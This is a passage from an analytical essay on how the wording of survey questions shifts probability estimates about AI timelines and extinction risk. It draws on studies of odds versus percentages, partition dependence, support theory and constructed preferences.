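A far larger shift appeared in an experiment on members of the public rather than AI researchers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, they asked the same sample for odds instead. Respondents first read ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

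| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both ratios are nearly six orders of magnitude. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270.

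The percentage answers had looked unremarkable. The public's 2% for extinction caused by AI lay between the medians of the two groups in the institute's forecasting tournament, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger suggested that people who name a low probability often cannot tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist and said maybe 15% when asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction.

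The follow-up survey asked for odds instead of percentages and gave respondents examples to read. Respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high. To separate these causes, researchers would need one group that gives percentages after reading the examples and another that gives odds without reading them.

A later test suggests that the examples affected the answers. When the researchers removed the rarest ones, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction is as unlikely as anything they were shown. If so, their answers rank the risk without measuring it. Percentages have a similar weakness near zero. In 2022, a quarter of the Expert Survey's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome 0%, which could mean one in a thousand, one in a billion or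 impossible.

Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her guess, whereas examples lowered the public's answers on extinction. One guess proves little, but the exercise illustrates how researchers can use risks of known frequency to test which way of asking is more accurate. Applying the result to extinction is harder, because there is no past frequency to check against.

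The effect may be smaller among AI researchers. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the tournament, one of its employees argued that most experts already had considered views on the subject and that superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities than the public. Grace and colleagues likewise expect expertise and quantitative training to help. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, with a median for extinction of 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. This is the opposite of what one would expect if practice with rare events lowered people's estimates. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about AI risk because they are already worried.

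None of this replaces a test on experts, which the institute had not run at the time of the interview. An effect much smaller than the effect on the public would still matter. If the change of scale lowered AI researchers' answers by a factor of only 100, a median of 5% would become 1 in 2,000.

### An added example that made no difference

Some wording changes have no visible effect. The Expert Survey asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, on a five-step scale from "much less" to "much more". Respondents first read a definition and some examples, such as research on long-term existential risks and on making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret. Before 2023, everyone saw the same four examples. In 2023, a random half saw another, about measuring and reducing biases in AI models.

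Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two halves (t(1327) = −.58, p = .564, d = −.03). The two averages were only about half a standard error apart (the t value) and differed by 3% of a standard deviation (the d value). The extra example could well have mattered, because a researcher who worries about unfair hiring software but not about extinction might support more safety research once the term clearly includes work on bias.

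With about 665 people in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size d runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.08. One step on the scale is about one standard deviation, so the example is unlikely to have moved the average by more than a seventh of a step. Across both halves, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority.

The example about bias does not show that examples are harmless in general. It had no number attached, while the examples in the odds experiment came with numbers that respondents could copy or adjust. It also appeared alongside four others, and the question asked for a priority in words, not a probability.

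### Which changes moved the answers

Researchers respond sensibly to some differences between questions. In 2023, one group estimated the probability that HLMI would dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. A separate group judged an argument that AI could cause such a speed-up in less than five years. Its median answer was "about even chance", which falls between those two estimates. The time limit on the extinction question also moved answers in the right direction.

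In each of these cases, the questions differed by an explicit number of years. Answers conflicted where respondents would have had to work out for themselves how one event relates to another. To notice the conflict between the HLMI and FAOL answers, a person has to break occupations down into tasks. To notice the conflict between the extinction answers, a person asked about AI in general has to remember that loss of control is one of the possibilities. Respondents also couldn't compare their answers to the questions in these pairs, because each person was randomly assigned only one of the two. People who gave a two-year and a 30-year probability saw both questions and could keep their answers in order.

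People disagree about whether the largest shifts are the same kind of effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from late 2025, criticises the wording of a different question. It cites the 750,000-fold difference between percentages and odds, and the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, as evidence of how far wording can bias answers. One of the panel's researchers replied that the 750,000-fold difference reflects the difficulty of measuring low probabilities, whereas framing is mainly about how a question is phrased. The researcher added that people can reasonably disagree about whether all tasks amount to all occupations.

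If both replies are right, neither of the two largest shifts clearly shows that wording alone changed a forecast. The difference between the extinction questions is harder to explain this way, because both use percentages, the typical answers are not especially small, and the general question plainly includes loss of control. But that difference is only a few percentage points.

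## How the list of options changes a probability

When the Expert Survey asks how good or bad the long-run impact of HLMI will be, respondents spread 100% over five options, from extremely good to extremely bad. A shorter list might have offered only "extremely bad" and "anything else", and a longer one might have separated human extinction from other disasters. The list does not affect what will happen, so a respondent should give an extremely bad outcome the same probability on every list. In experiments since the 1970s, however, people have given the same event different probabilities when the possibilities were divided differently, an effect called partition dependence.

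### Causes left out of a fault tree

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a system might fail. Each tree begins with a failure, such as a car that will not start, and branches into possible causes, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition system. A final branch for "all other problems" makes the list complete.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people would make up for causes missing from a fault tree. One group saw a tree with seven branches and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. Another group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems". The first group had given 7.8% to "all other problems" and 39% to the three removed branches, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 46.8%.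 They gave it only 14% and assigned the rest of the missing probability to the branches that were still on the tree.

Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, though a smaller one. When three branches were missing, their estimate for other problems rose about half as much as it should have. People also gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two separate branches instead of one, but adding detail underneath the branches had little effect.

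The usual explanation was that people underestimate causes missing from the fault tree because those causes do not come to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this against two alternatives. People may find "all other problems" ambiguous and count a missing cause under one of the listed branches. Or they may trust that the tree lists every important cause, in which case a small estimate for everything else would be reasonable.

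### Why naming possibilities makes them seem more likely

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads it. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

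where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B.

Unpacking a description means naming the specific ways a broad event could happen. This can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make the familiar ones more vivid, which increases support for the event. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students estimated a 58% probability that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

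Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 3 and "unnatural causes" has a support of 2, so the judged probability of a natural cause is 3/5, or 60%. Listing examples can change this probability without telling anyone anything new about how people die. If a list of diseases raises the first number to 4, the probability becomes 4/6, or 67%. If a list of accidents and crimes raises the second number to 3 instead, the probability falls to 3/6, or 50%.

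The formula also implies that the probabilities of two complementary descriptions add up to 100%, and Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed this. The total exceeds 100% when people judge three or more possibilities separately. The excess was larger when people judged the probability of a single case than when they estimated how many out of a large number of cases would have a given outcome.

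### Whether Sunday will be the hottest day

The wording of a question can change the probability people give even when neither version names more possibilities than the other. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) compared asking for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week with asking for the probability that the hottest day of that week would be Sunday. Apart from ties, these are the same event, but the first wording poses a yes-or-no question, while the second brings to mind a choice among seven days.

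Someone with no reason to favour any of K options may give each an equal probability, 1/K, which Fox and Rottenstreich call the ignorance prior. For Sunday, it is 1/2 with the yes-or-no wording and 1/7, about 14%, with the which-day wording. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports the median answers of University of Chicago undergraduates. The median was 15% with the which-day wording, almost exactly the ignorance prior, and 30% with the yes-or-no wording, between 1/7 and 1/2.

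Fox and Rottenstreich also asked whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday, to rule out the possibility that the which-day wording simply makes people give lower numbers. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so for this question the which-day wording has an ignorance prior of 71%, against 50% for the other wording. It also produced higher answers, averaging 72% against 61%.

The effect also appeared when participants had some relevant information. In another experiment, they learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and read part of a recommendation letter for one of them. The median probability that she would get an offer was 40% with a yes-or-no wording and 23% with a wording that compared her with the other applicants. In a further experiment, with real money, participants chose between a sure payment and a larger one they would get only if General Motors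 had the day's best-performing stock among the 30 in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The share who took the bet was 23% with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the wording that asked which stock would perform best.

Each of these groups had only 20 to 74 people. In 2024, Ding and Feldman repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans recruited online, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. Their study was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Ding and Feldman replaced General Motors with IBM because General Motors had left the Dow Jones. The effect sizes in the table are the differences between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

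| Event | Median, yes-or-no wording | Median, which-one wording | Ignorance prior, which-one wording | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title | 20% | 15% | 14% | 0.15 |
| IBM's stock rises most | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.08 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% | 0.48 |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |

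All five differences are in the predicted direction, but the one for lacrosse was significant in only one of two tests, and the one for IBM could easily be due to chance. The bet on IBM was chosen by 21% of people with the yes-or-no wording and 24% with the other. Ding and Feldman consider the replication mostly successful, with effects that are weaker and depend more on context than the original paper suggested. The effect size for the weekday question was 0.87 in 2003.

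Some features of the new study may have weakened the effect. Ding and Feldman told everyone that seven teams compete for the lacrosse title and, in the betting question, reminded them that the Dow Jones contains 30 stocks. Participants given the yes-or-no wording could therefore work out 1/7 or 1/30 on their own. Many seem to have done so, since 41% of that group answered within five percentage points of 1/30 for IBM, the same share as in the other group. Participants also had to give the probability that each event would not happen, which may have drawn the which-one group's attention to the two-way split.

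Ignorance priors don't fully explain the answers to the job question. The median answer with the yes-or-no wording was 70%, above both priors, so the letter must have affected people's answers more than either prior did.

### What happens when people know more

In the Sunday experiment, people had to think of the seven options themselves, but a survey question with a printed list supplies the options. Fox and Clemen (2005) ran five studies of such lists in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. The first two showed partition dependence for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. The next two tested whether knowledge of the subject reduces partition dependence, and the last tested leading experts in decision analysis.

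In one experiment, Fox and Clemen separated the effect of naming an option from the effect of giving it its own line. They asked for the probability that a school other than Wharton would be the next to top *Business Week*'s ranking of business schools. Replacing "a school other than Wharton" with "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" did not raise the answers, but giving each of those schools its own line raised the total. Support theory in its original form predicts an increase in both cases. People asked about business schools presumably think of Harvard without a reminder, so naming it adds nothing, but they still assign some probability to each separate line. The same explanation fits the fault trees, where splitting a branch had a larger effect than adding detail below it.

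To test the effect of knowledge, Fox and Clemen asked MBA students where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. One list had three ranges up to 4,000 and one above it, while the other had one range up to 4,000 and three above it. Each student used one list for the NASDAQ and the other for the Jakarta index, depending on the last digit of the student's phone number. The students could therefore see that the choice of ranges was arbitrary, which makes it hard to attribute the results to students treating the list as a hint from an expert.

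The experts were members of the Decision Analysis Society, who help others estimate probabilities as part of their work. They judged how many members the society would have in five years. One group saw "more than 1,000" as a single option out of five, while the other saw that range split into four of the five options.

| Event | Median when it was one option | Median when it was several options |
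|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4 options) | 75% (3 of 4) |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) |
| More than 1,000 members in the society | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) |

The typical student rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and the median answers were exactly the ignorance priors. For the NASDAQ, where the median rating was 7 out of 10, the list still doubled the probability. The decision analysts' answers were further from the ignorance priors of 20% and 80%, but they also more than doubled.

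See, Fox and Rottenstreich ran an experiment, described by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, that directly varied how much participants knew. Participants watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each shape and colour had appeared. Their estimates were too close to 1/4 for the four shapes and too close to 1/2 for the two colours. Participants who had seen more repetitions at a slower speed still made these errors, but smaller ones.

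### A formula for the pull

Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from the ignorance prior and then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe the result as a weighted average of the support for an event and an equal share for each option. In a simple form,

judged probability = (1 − w) × b + w × m/K.

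Here b is the belief the person would report if the list had no influence. K is the number of options on the list, and m is the number of those options that make up the event, so m/K is the event's ignorance prior. The strength of the pull, w, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the list to 1 for someone who relies on it entirely.

Take the decision analysts. If their belief was 9.3% and w was 0.25, the formula gives

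- 0.75 × 9.3% + 0.25 × 1/5 = 12% when "more than 1,000 members" was one option of five, and
- 0.75 × 9.3% + 0.25 × 4/5 = 27% when it was four options of five.

Fox and Clemen found these two medians. The medians for the NASDAQ fit a w of 0.5, and those for the Jakarta index fit a w of 1.

The formula describes the size and direction of the shift but doesn't explain the mental process behind it. It would fit equally well if people started from their own belief and then hedged towards an even split. It also assumes that people use the list as it stands. They may instead sort the options into groups first, which can change the result. In an investment experiment, Langer and Fox told students to divide their savings between two fictional vendors and then among each vendor's funds. One vendor offered two of the three investments (stocks, bonds and real estate), and the other offered the third.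 The median share given to real estate was 38% when its vendor offered nothing else, and 20% or 24% when its vendor also offered another investment.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the number of options also affects the answers of people who give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Fox and Levav found a related habit in judgments of conditional probability. People divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, cross out those that the condition excludes, and count the rest. This can give the wrong answer. In one game, a prize is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks a door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Many people count two closed doors and conclude that each has a 1/2 chance of hiding the prize, but the other closed door has a 2/3 chance and the contestant's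 door has a 1/3 chance.

### Five outcomes for HLMI

The Expert Survey's question about the impact of HLMI asks for conditional probabilities on a printed list. In 2023, the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%, as Grace and colleagues report. With five options, the ignorance prior is 20%. If w were 0.2, someone who believed that the probability was 1.25% would answer

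0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 20% = 1% + 4% = 5%.

Four of the five percentage points would come from the list. On a list with only "extremely bad" and "not extremely bad", the same person would answer 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 11%. If the organisers kept the other four options and split "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes", the total for those two would be 1% + 0.2 × 2/6, or about 8%.

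Nobody knows w for this question, and the same answer of 5% is compatible with different beliefs.

| Strength of the pull, w | Belief behind an answer of 5% | Answer on a two-option list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1.25% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 12.5% |

The table stops at 0.25 because a stronger pull would require a belief below zero. Under the formula, a respondent with a pull of w cannot answer less than w × 20% on this list. At least half of the 2023 respondents answered 5% or less, so each of those respondents had a w of at most 0.25. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues used the same five labels, and its median for "extremely bad" was 2%. At least half of that sample therefore had a w of 0.1 or less, if the formula applies to them at all.

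Some respondents seem to have felt no pull. In 2023, 64% gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad option a probability above zero, so 36% gave at least one of them 0%. Even a weak pull should have kept these people above zero, unless they rounded a small number down. A w of 0.2 is therefore better read as an example of how much a list could matter than as an estimate for the typical AI researcher. The pull could still be strong for a minority, and it could change the average more than the median.

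These numbers would also change if a respondent grouped the five options as good, neutral and bad, gave each group a third, and then split the bad third equally between its two options. The ignorance prior for "extremely bad" would then be 1/6 instead of 1/5, and with a w of 0.2, an answer of 5% would correspond to a belief of about 2%.

Comparisons between survey rounds are safer, because the organisers used the same list each time. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. A constant pull from the list cannot cause such a fall, but it can make the fall look smaller. If w is 0.2, answers move only 0.8 points for each point that beliefs move, so a five-point fall in the answers would mean a fall of about six points in beliefs.

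The survey's direct questions about extinction seem to test whether the list of options affects answers. Each asks for a single probability, which suggests a two-way split between the outcome happening and not happening, with an ignorance prior of 50%. If the list matters, answers should be higher than on the five-option question. The mean was 16% for the general extinction question and 9% for "extremely bad". A w of about 0.24 would produce this difference, but it would also raise the median from 5% to about 12%, and the median for the general extinction question was 5%.

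The direct question's higher mean is striking because extinction or permanent disempowerment is only one kind of extremely bad outcome, and the five-option question also tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Both differences should make answers to the five-option question higher. However, the direct question names "permanent and severe disempowerment", while the five-option question gives only extinction as an example. Some respondents may not have thought of disempowerment until they read the word, in which case unpacking, not the number of options, raised their answers.

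All respondents received the five-option question and one of the three extinction questions. Some may have repeated an earlier number to be consistent, which would bring the medians closer together. A clean test would keep the words "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and the assumption about HLMI, and change only the other options.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

A list of three options caused a public dispute in late 2025. In an early survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), panelists divided 100% among three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for "none of these". On average, experts gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

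*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the slow scenario already contained a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI systems write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose this scenario or a faster one. The paper raises the concern that the list could anchor respondents, making substantial progress look like the least that could happen, and favors a slow scenario with almost no progress.

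One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that the question asks which scenario best matches reality, so stagnation counts as slow progress because it is closer to that than to the other two scenarios. The researcher trusted the panelists to understand this and added that the question was not meant to cover extreme possibilities. A longer list would have made the survey more tiring, and other questions covered a wider range. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

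The reply shows that the three options cover every case, but partition dependence also occurs on complete lists. The critic pointed out that nobody can measure a list's influence from one version of it, but the formula gives a rough idea of what a second version might show. Adding a fourth option for almost no progress would raise the combined ignorance prior for slow progress or less from 1/3 to 2/4. With a w of 0.2, the 28% would become about 31%, and the 23% for rapid progress would become about 21%. These changes are small compared with the doubling in the HLMI example because the panelists' answers were already fairly close to equal shares. AI has advanced quickly since the dispute, which makes the slow scenario look less demanding than it did in 2025, but that doesn't show how panelists would have answered with a longer list.

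The more serious problem was that the institute first reported the answers as the chance that each scenario would happen, when panelists had been asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The critic gave the example of two panelists who both expect 30% of their colleagues to choose slow progress. Both answer 30%, even though one is 51% sure of that forecast and the other is 99% sure.

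A predicted share can equal a probability under special conditions. Let p be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid, h the share of colleagues who would choose "rapid" if it was, and l the share who would choose it if it was not. The share the panelist should expect on average is

expected share = p × h + (1 − p) × l.

If all experts will recognise rapid progress when it happens, and none will report it when it doesn't, the expected share who say progress was rapid equals the probability that it was (p). But experts often disagree about how much AI has advanced. If 60% would say progress was rapid when it was (h), and 20% would say so when it wasn't (l), an expected share of 23% corresponds to a p of only 7.5%. Panelists may also report the most likely share instead of the average. For example, volcanologists in 2050 will nearly all agree on whether a particular volcano has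 erupted, so a panelist who considers an eruption 51% likely might answer that 100% of them will say it has.

The report's author defended the format as a way to reward accuracy on questions that have no objective answer. Nobody can measure whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panelists who say so in 2030 and compare the count with each forecast. The author promised to add the "best matching" qualification but still defended calling the results probabilities. Another forum user, titotal, then took up the argument, and by 2 December 2025 the institute had made a larger correction. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that rapid progress matches reality best.

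A list of options can influence predicted shares as well as probabilities, because people tend to spread many quantities evenly across the options. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe an experiment in which business students assigned weights to what mattered to them in a future job. "Job security" received a weight of 0.30. When the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of the student's own position, the two parts received 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 together. The corrected wording clarifies what the panelists predicted, but any influence of the three options on their predictions remains.

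### Evidence from AI researchers themselves

No published survey appears to have randomly given AI researchers different lists of options for the same event. Grace and colleagues randomly varied the timing format, the milestone, the wording of the extinction question and the examples of safety research, but they report only one list of outcomes for HLMI. The panel report's author said that the institute was running framing tests within the panel and would publish the results, but did not say whether any of the tests changes the list.

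Partition dependence among AI researchers is therefore inferred from experiments on other people. The decision analysts are probably the closest comparison, because they too were experts used to working with numbers. They were predicting the size of their own society only five years ahead, yet the list of options still more than doubled their answer. AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but much less about the long-run effects of machines better than humans at every task. If the effect of the list depends on how well people know the event they are judging, it could be stronger for the impact of HLMI than for a question about next year's models.

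## The view that researchers have no settled probability to report

When two forms of a question produce different probabilities, the researcher may believe neither. On this view, a researcher who opens the survey has no probability for HLMI in 20 years' time, only a loose collection of thoughts about AI. The question reminds her of some of these thoughts, and she turns them into a number. A different question would have reminded her of different thoughts, and she would have given a different number.

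If this is right, no wording of the question can reveal her true answer, because she doesn't have one. One of the numbers could still be the better forecast, since HLMI will either exist in 20 years or not, but it would not be a better report of what she thought before the survey.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic argues that preferences, and beliefs too, often don't exist until people state them. He compares them to the calls of a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," unlike two other umpires, who call pitches as they see them and as they are.

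### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of their experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

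One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

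Choosing between bets and pricing them are both ways to find out which one a person prefers, but here the two methods gave opposite results. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the risk, while people choosing focus more on the chances. In a later experiment, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a restaurant dinner or a week of free films, which are harder to convert into a price.

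The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and designed their experiments around 13 possible objections, but the reversals remained. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. AI researchers who forecast HLMI have none of these aids. They may wait decades to learn the outcome, and they lose nothing by being inconsistent.

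Even so, these experiments don't show that people have no lasting preferences. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences shift while people are making a decision, then return to where they had been within a week, or even within 15 minutes. This fits the idea that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, but something about the earlier preferences must have lasted for people to return to them.

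### How people put together a survey answer

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a similar account of political surveys. They argued that most people carry around a mix of often conflicting "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, rather than the existing opinions that survey researchers usually assumed they were measuring. A question brings some considerations to mind, especially those that earlier questions or recent events have made easy to recall. The person then answers by relying on one strong consideration or weighing several.

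In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The share was 73% among people who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The earlier question probably made people think about fairness, though it gave them no new facts about Soviet journalists.

Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, analysed interviews about three issues, including government services and aid to Black Americans, to see whether people have conflicting considerations. Interviewers asked people what came to mind as they considered each question, and repeated the questions about a month later. About 40% gave reasons on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did so over the two interviews.

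An AI researcher could easily be in the same position. Suppose that in 2023 she knew that language models had improved quickly and that robots still struggled to fold laundry. She would give an early date for HLMI if the question made her think of the models and a late one if it made her think of the robots. The FAOL question fits this account well, because respondents reach it just after naming a job they expect to be among the last automated.

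### How much researchers had thought about the question

People are more likely to make up an answer on the spot if they have not already thought about the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% answered "a great deal". For the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the figure was 10.3%. Yet respondents answered, on average, 96% of the questions they saw, and the organisers estimated that the median person would finish the whole survey in 16 minutes. Many researchers were evidently willing to give numerical estimates about subjects they had not studied closely.

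Grace and colleagues reported the 7.6% to show that people with a strong interest in the subject had not dominated the survey. The figure is weaker evidence that respondents lacked beliefs than it looks, because "a great deal" was the strongest answer available, and someone who had thought about HLMI "a lot" could well have a considered view. Researchers also know many relevant facts about AI, even if they have never used them to estimate a date. But their expertise may not protect them from wording effects, which Zaller and Feldman say appear among all types of respondents, not only those who know little about an issue.

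The survey's organisers come close to this view when they discuss accuracy. They write that if seemingly unimportant changes of wording lead to large changes in the answers, even the aggregate answer to a question is probably "not an accurate guide". This differs from claiming that researchers have no settled probability, since a firmly held belief can also be inaccurate. The two claims are related, though, because averaging many answers cancels out thoughts that happened to occur to only some respondents, but not a thought that the question prompted in all of them.

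Adamczewski writes that because the answers depend so much on the form of the question, purists might prefer to say that "expert opinion is undefined or unstable" rather than that experts disagree. He calls this a rather philosophical point and still combines the answers to different forms, because he thinks a useful summary requires it.

### Group results that barely change

Some results are stable from one survey to the next, whereas they should vary widely if researchers made up their answers from nothing. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Different groups of researchers also agree closely. In 2023, researchers from the two conferences covered by the earlier surveys and those from the newly added venues gave dates for a 50% chance of HLMI that were only about three months apart.

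The steady 5% median for an extremely bad outcome is weaker evidence of a settled view than it seems. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave such an outcome a probability of at least 10%, so slightly more answers in that range would have raised the median to 10%. By 2023 the share had fallen to 38%, but the median was still 5%. The median for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

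The HLMI forecasts are better evidence that the answers reflect something beyond the wording. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts (34 years) was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast (37 years). The time between the surveys accounts for more than one of those three years, but the comparison still understates the change because the 2022 figure also includes the earlier dates from the fixed-probabilities group. If the numbers were arbitrary, it would be hard to explain why the forecast dates moved closer after a year of rapid progress that included the launch of ChatGPT.

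Zaller and Feldman's account can explain both the stability and the change. If the same considerations are common among researchers in every round, and the same question brings them to mind, the median forecast will stay about the same. When AI is in the news, more researchers will think of recent progress as they answer, and their forecast dates will move earlier. Stable medians are therefore compatible with researchers constructing their answers when asked, though they are evidence against researchers answering at random.

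The overall share of a group giving each answer can also stay the same while individual members change theirs. A US election survey asked the same people in January and June 1980 whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia. The share in favour of cooperation was 41% in January and 43% in June. But only about half of the people gave the same answer both times, and Zaller and Feldman estimate that about 30% would have done so by chance. The share in favour barely moved because about as many people started supporting cooperation as stopped.

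### Asking the same researchers again

Testing whether individual AI researchers have stable beliefs requires asking the same people more than once. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues invited all 352 of the 2016 respondents to take part again, and 84 replied, including the 49 with matched HLMI answers. For those 49, the combined date for a 50% probability of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance.

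The two question formats show different patterns:

| Format | Question about HLMI | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until 10% | 17 | 20 |
| | Years until 50% | 47 | 40 |
| | Years until 90% | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Probability by year 10 | 2% | 1% |
| | Probability by year 20 | 10% | 4% |
| | Probability by year 40 | 22% | 10% |

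The fixed-years group became much more sceptical, and its medians fell by half or more. The fixed-probabilities group changed less, and its answers may have been even steadier than they appear in the table. Its 2016 medians of 17, 47 and 97 years are each three less than a round number, probably because Zhang and colleagues subtracted the three years between the surveys. If so, the original medians were 20, 50 and 100 years, and two of them were the same in 2019. But giving the same wait three years on moves the expected date of HLMI three years later, so the group may have become slightly less optimistic. Alternatively, respondents may have chosen 20 and 100 just because they are convenient numbers.

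These medians do not show how far each person moved. Zhang and colleagues found no significant overall shift in the fixed-probabilities group, but changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The group's mean wait for a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125, so at least one of the 27 people must have shortened their estimate by more than 300 years, though the typical change could still have been small.

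Even if every researcher repeated the same answer exactly, that would show only that the answer to one wording is stable. A researcher might always say "20 years" when asked when HLMI will reach a 50% chance, and always say "30%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years. Both answers would be repeatable, but they could not describe the same belief, because the first puts the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% and the second puts it at 30%.

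The researchers who answered twice show this kind of conflict between groups. In 2019, about half of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point for HLMI within 40 years, while about half of the fixed-years group gave HLMI a probability of 10% or less within the same period. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small and the people who chose to take part again may have differed. But although the fixed-probabilities group gave steadier answers, they still disagreed with those of the fixed-years group.

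An answer can be reliable even if someone constructs it on the spot. Most people have not memorised 17 × 24, but they can work out that it is 408, and they will get the same answer next week or if asked for 24 × 17. Researchers' probabilities for HLMI differ between forms of the question, even if the answers to any one form are steady.

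## The view that respondents answer different questions

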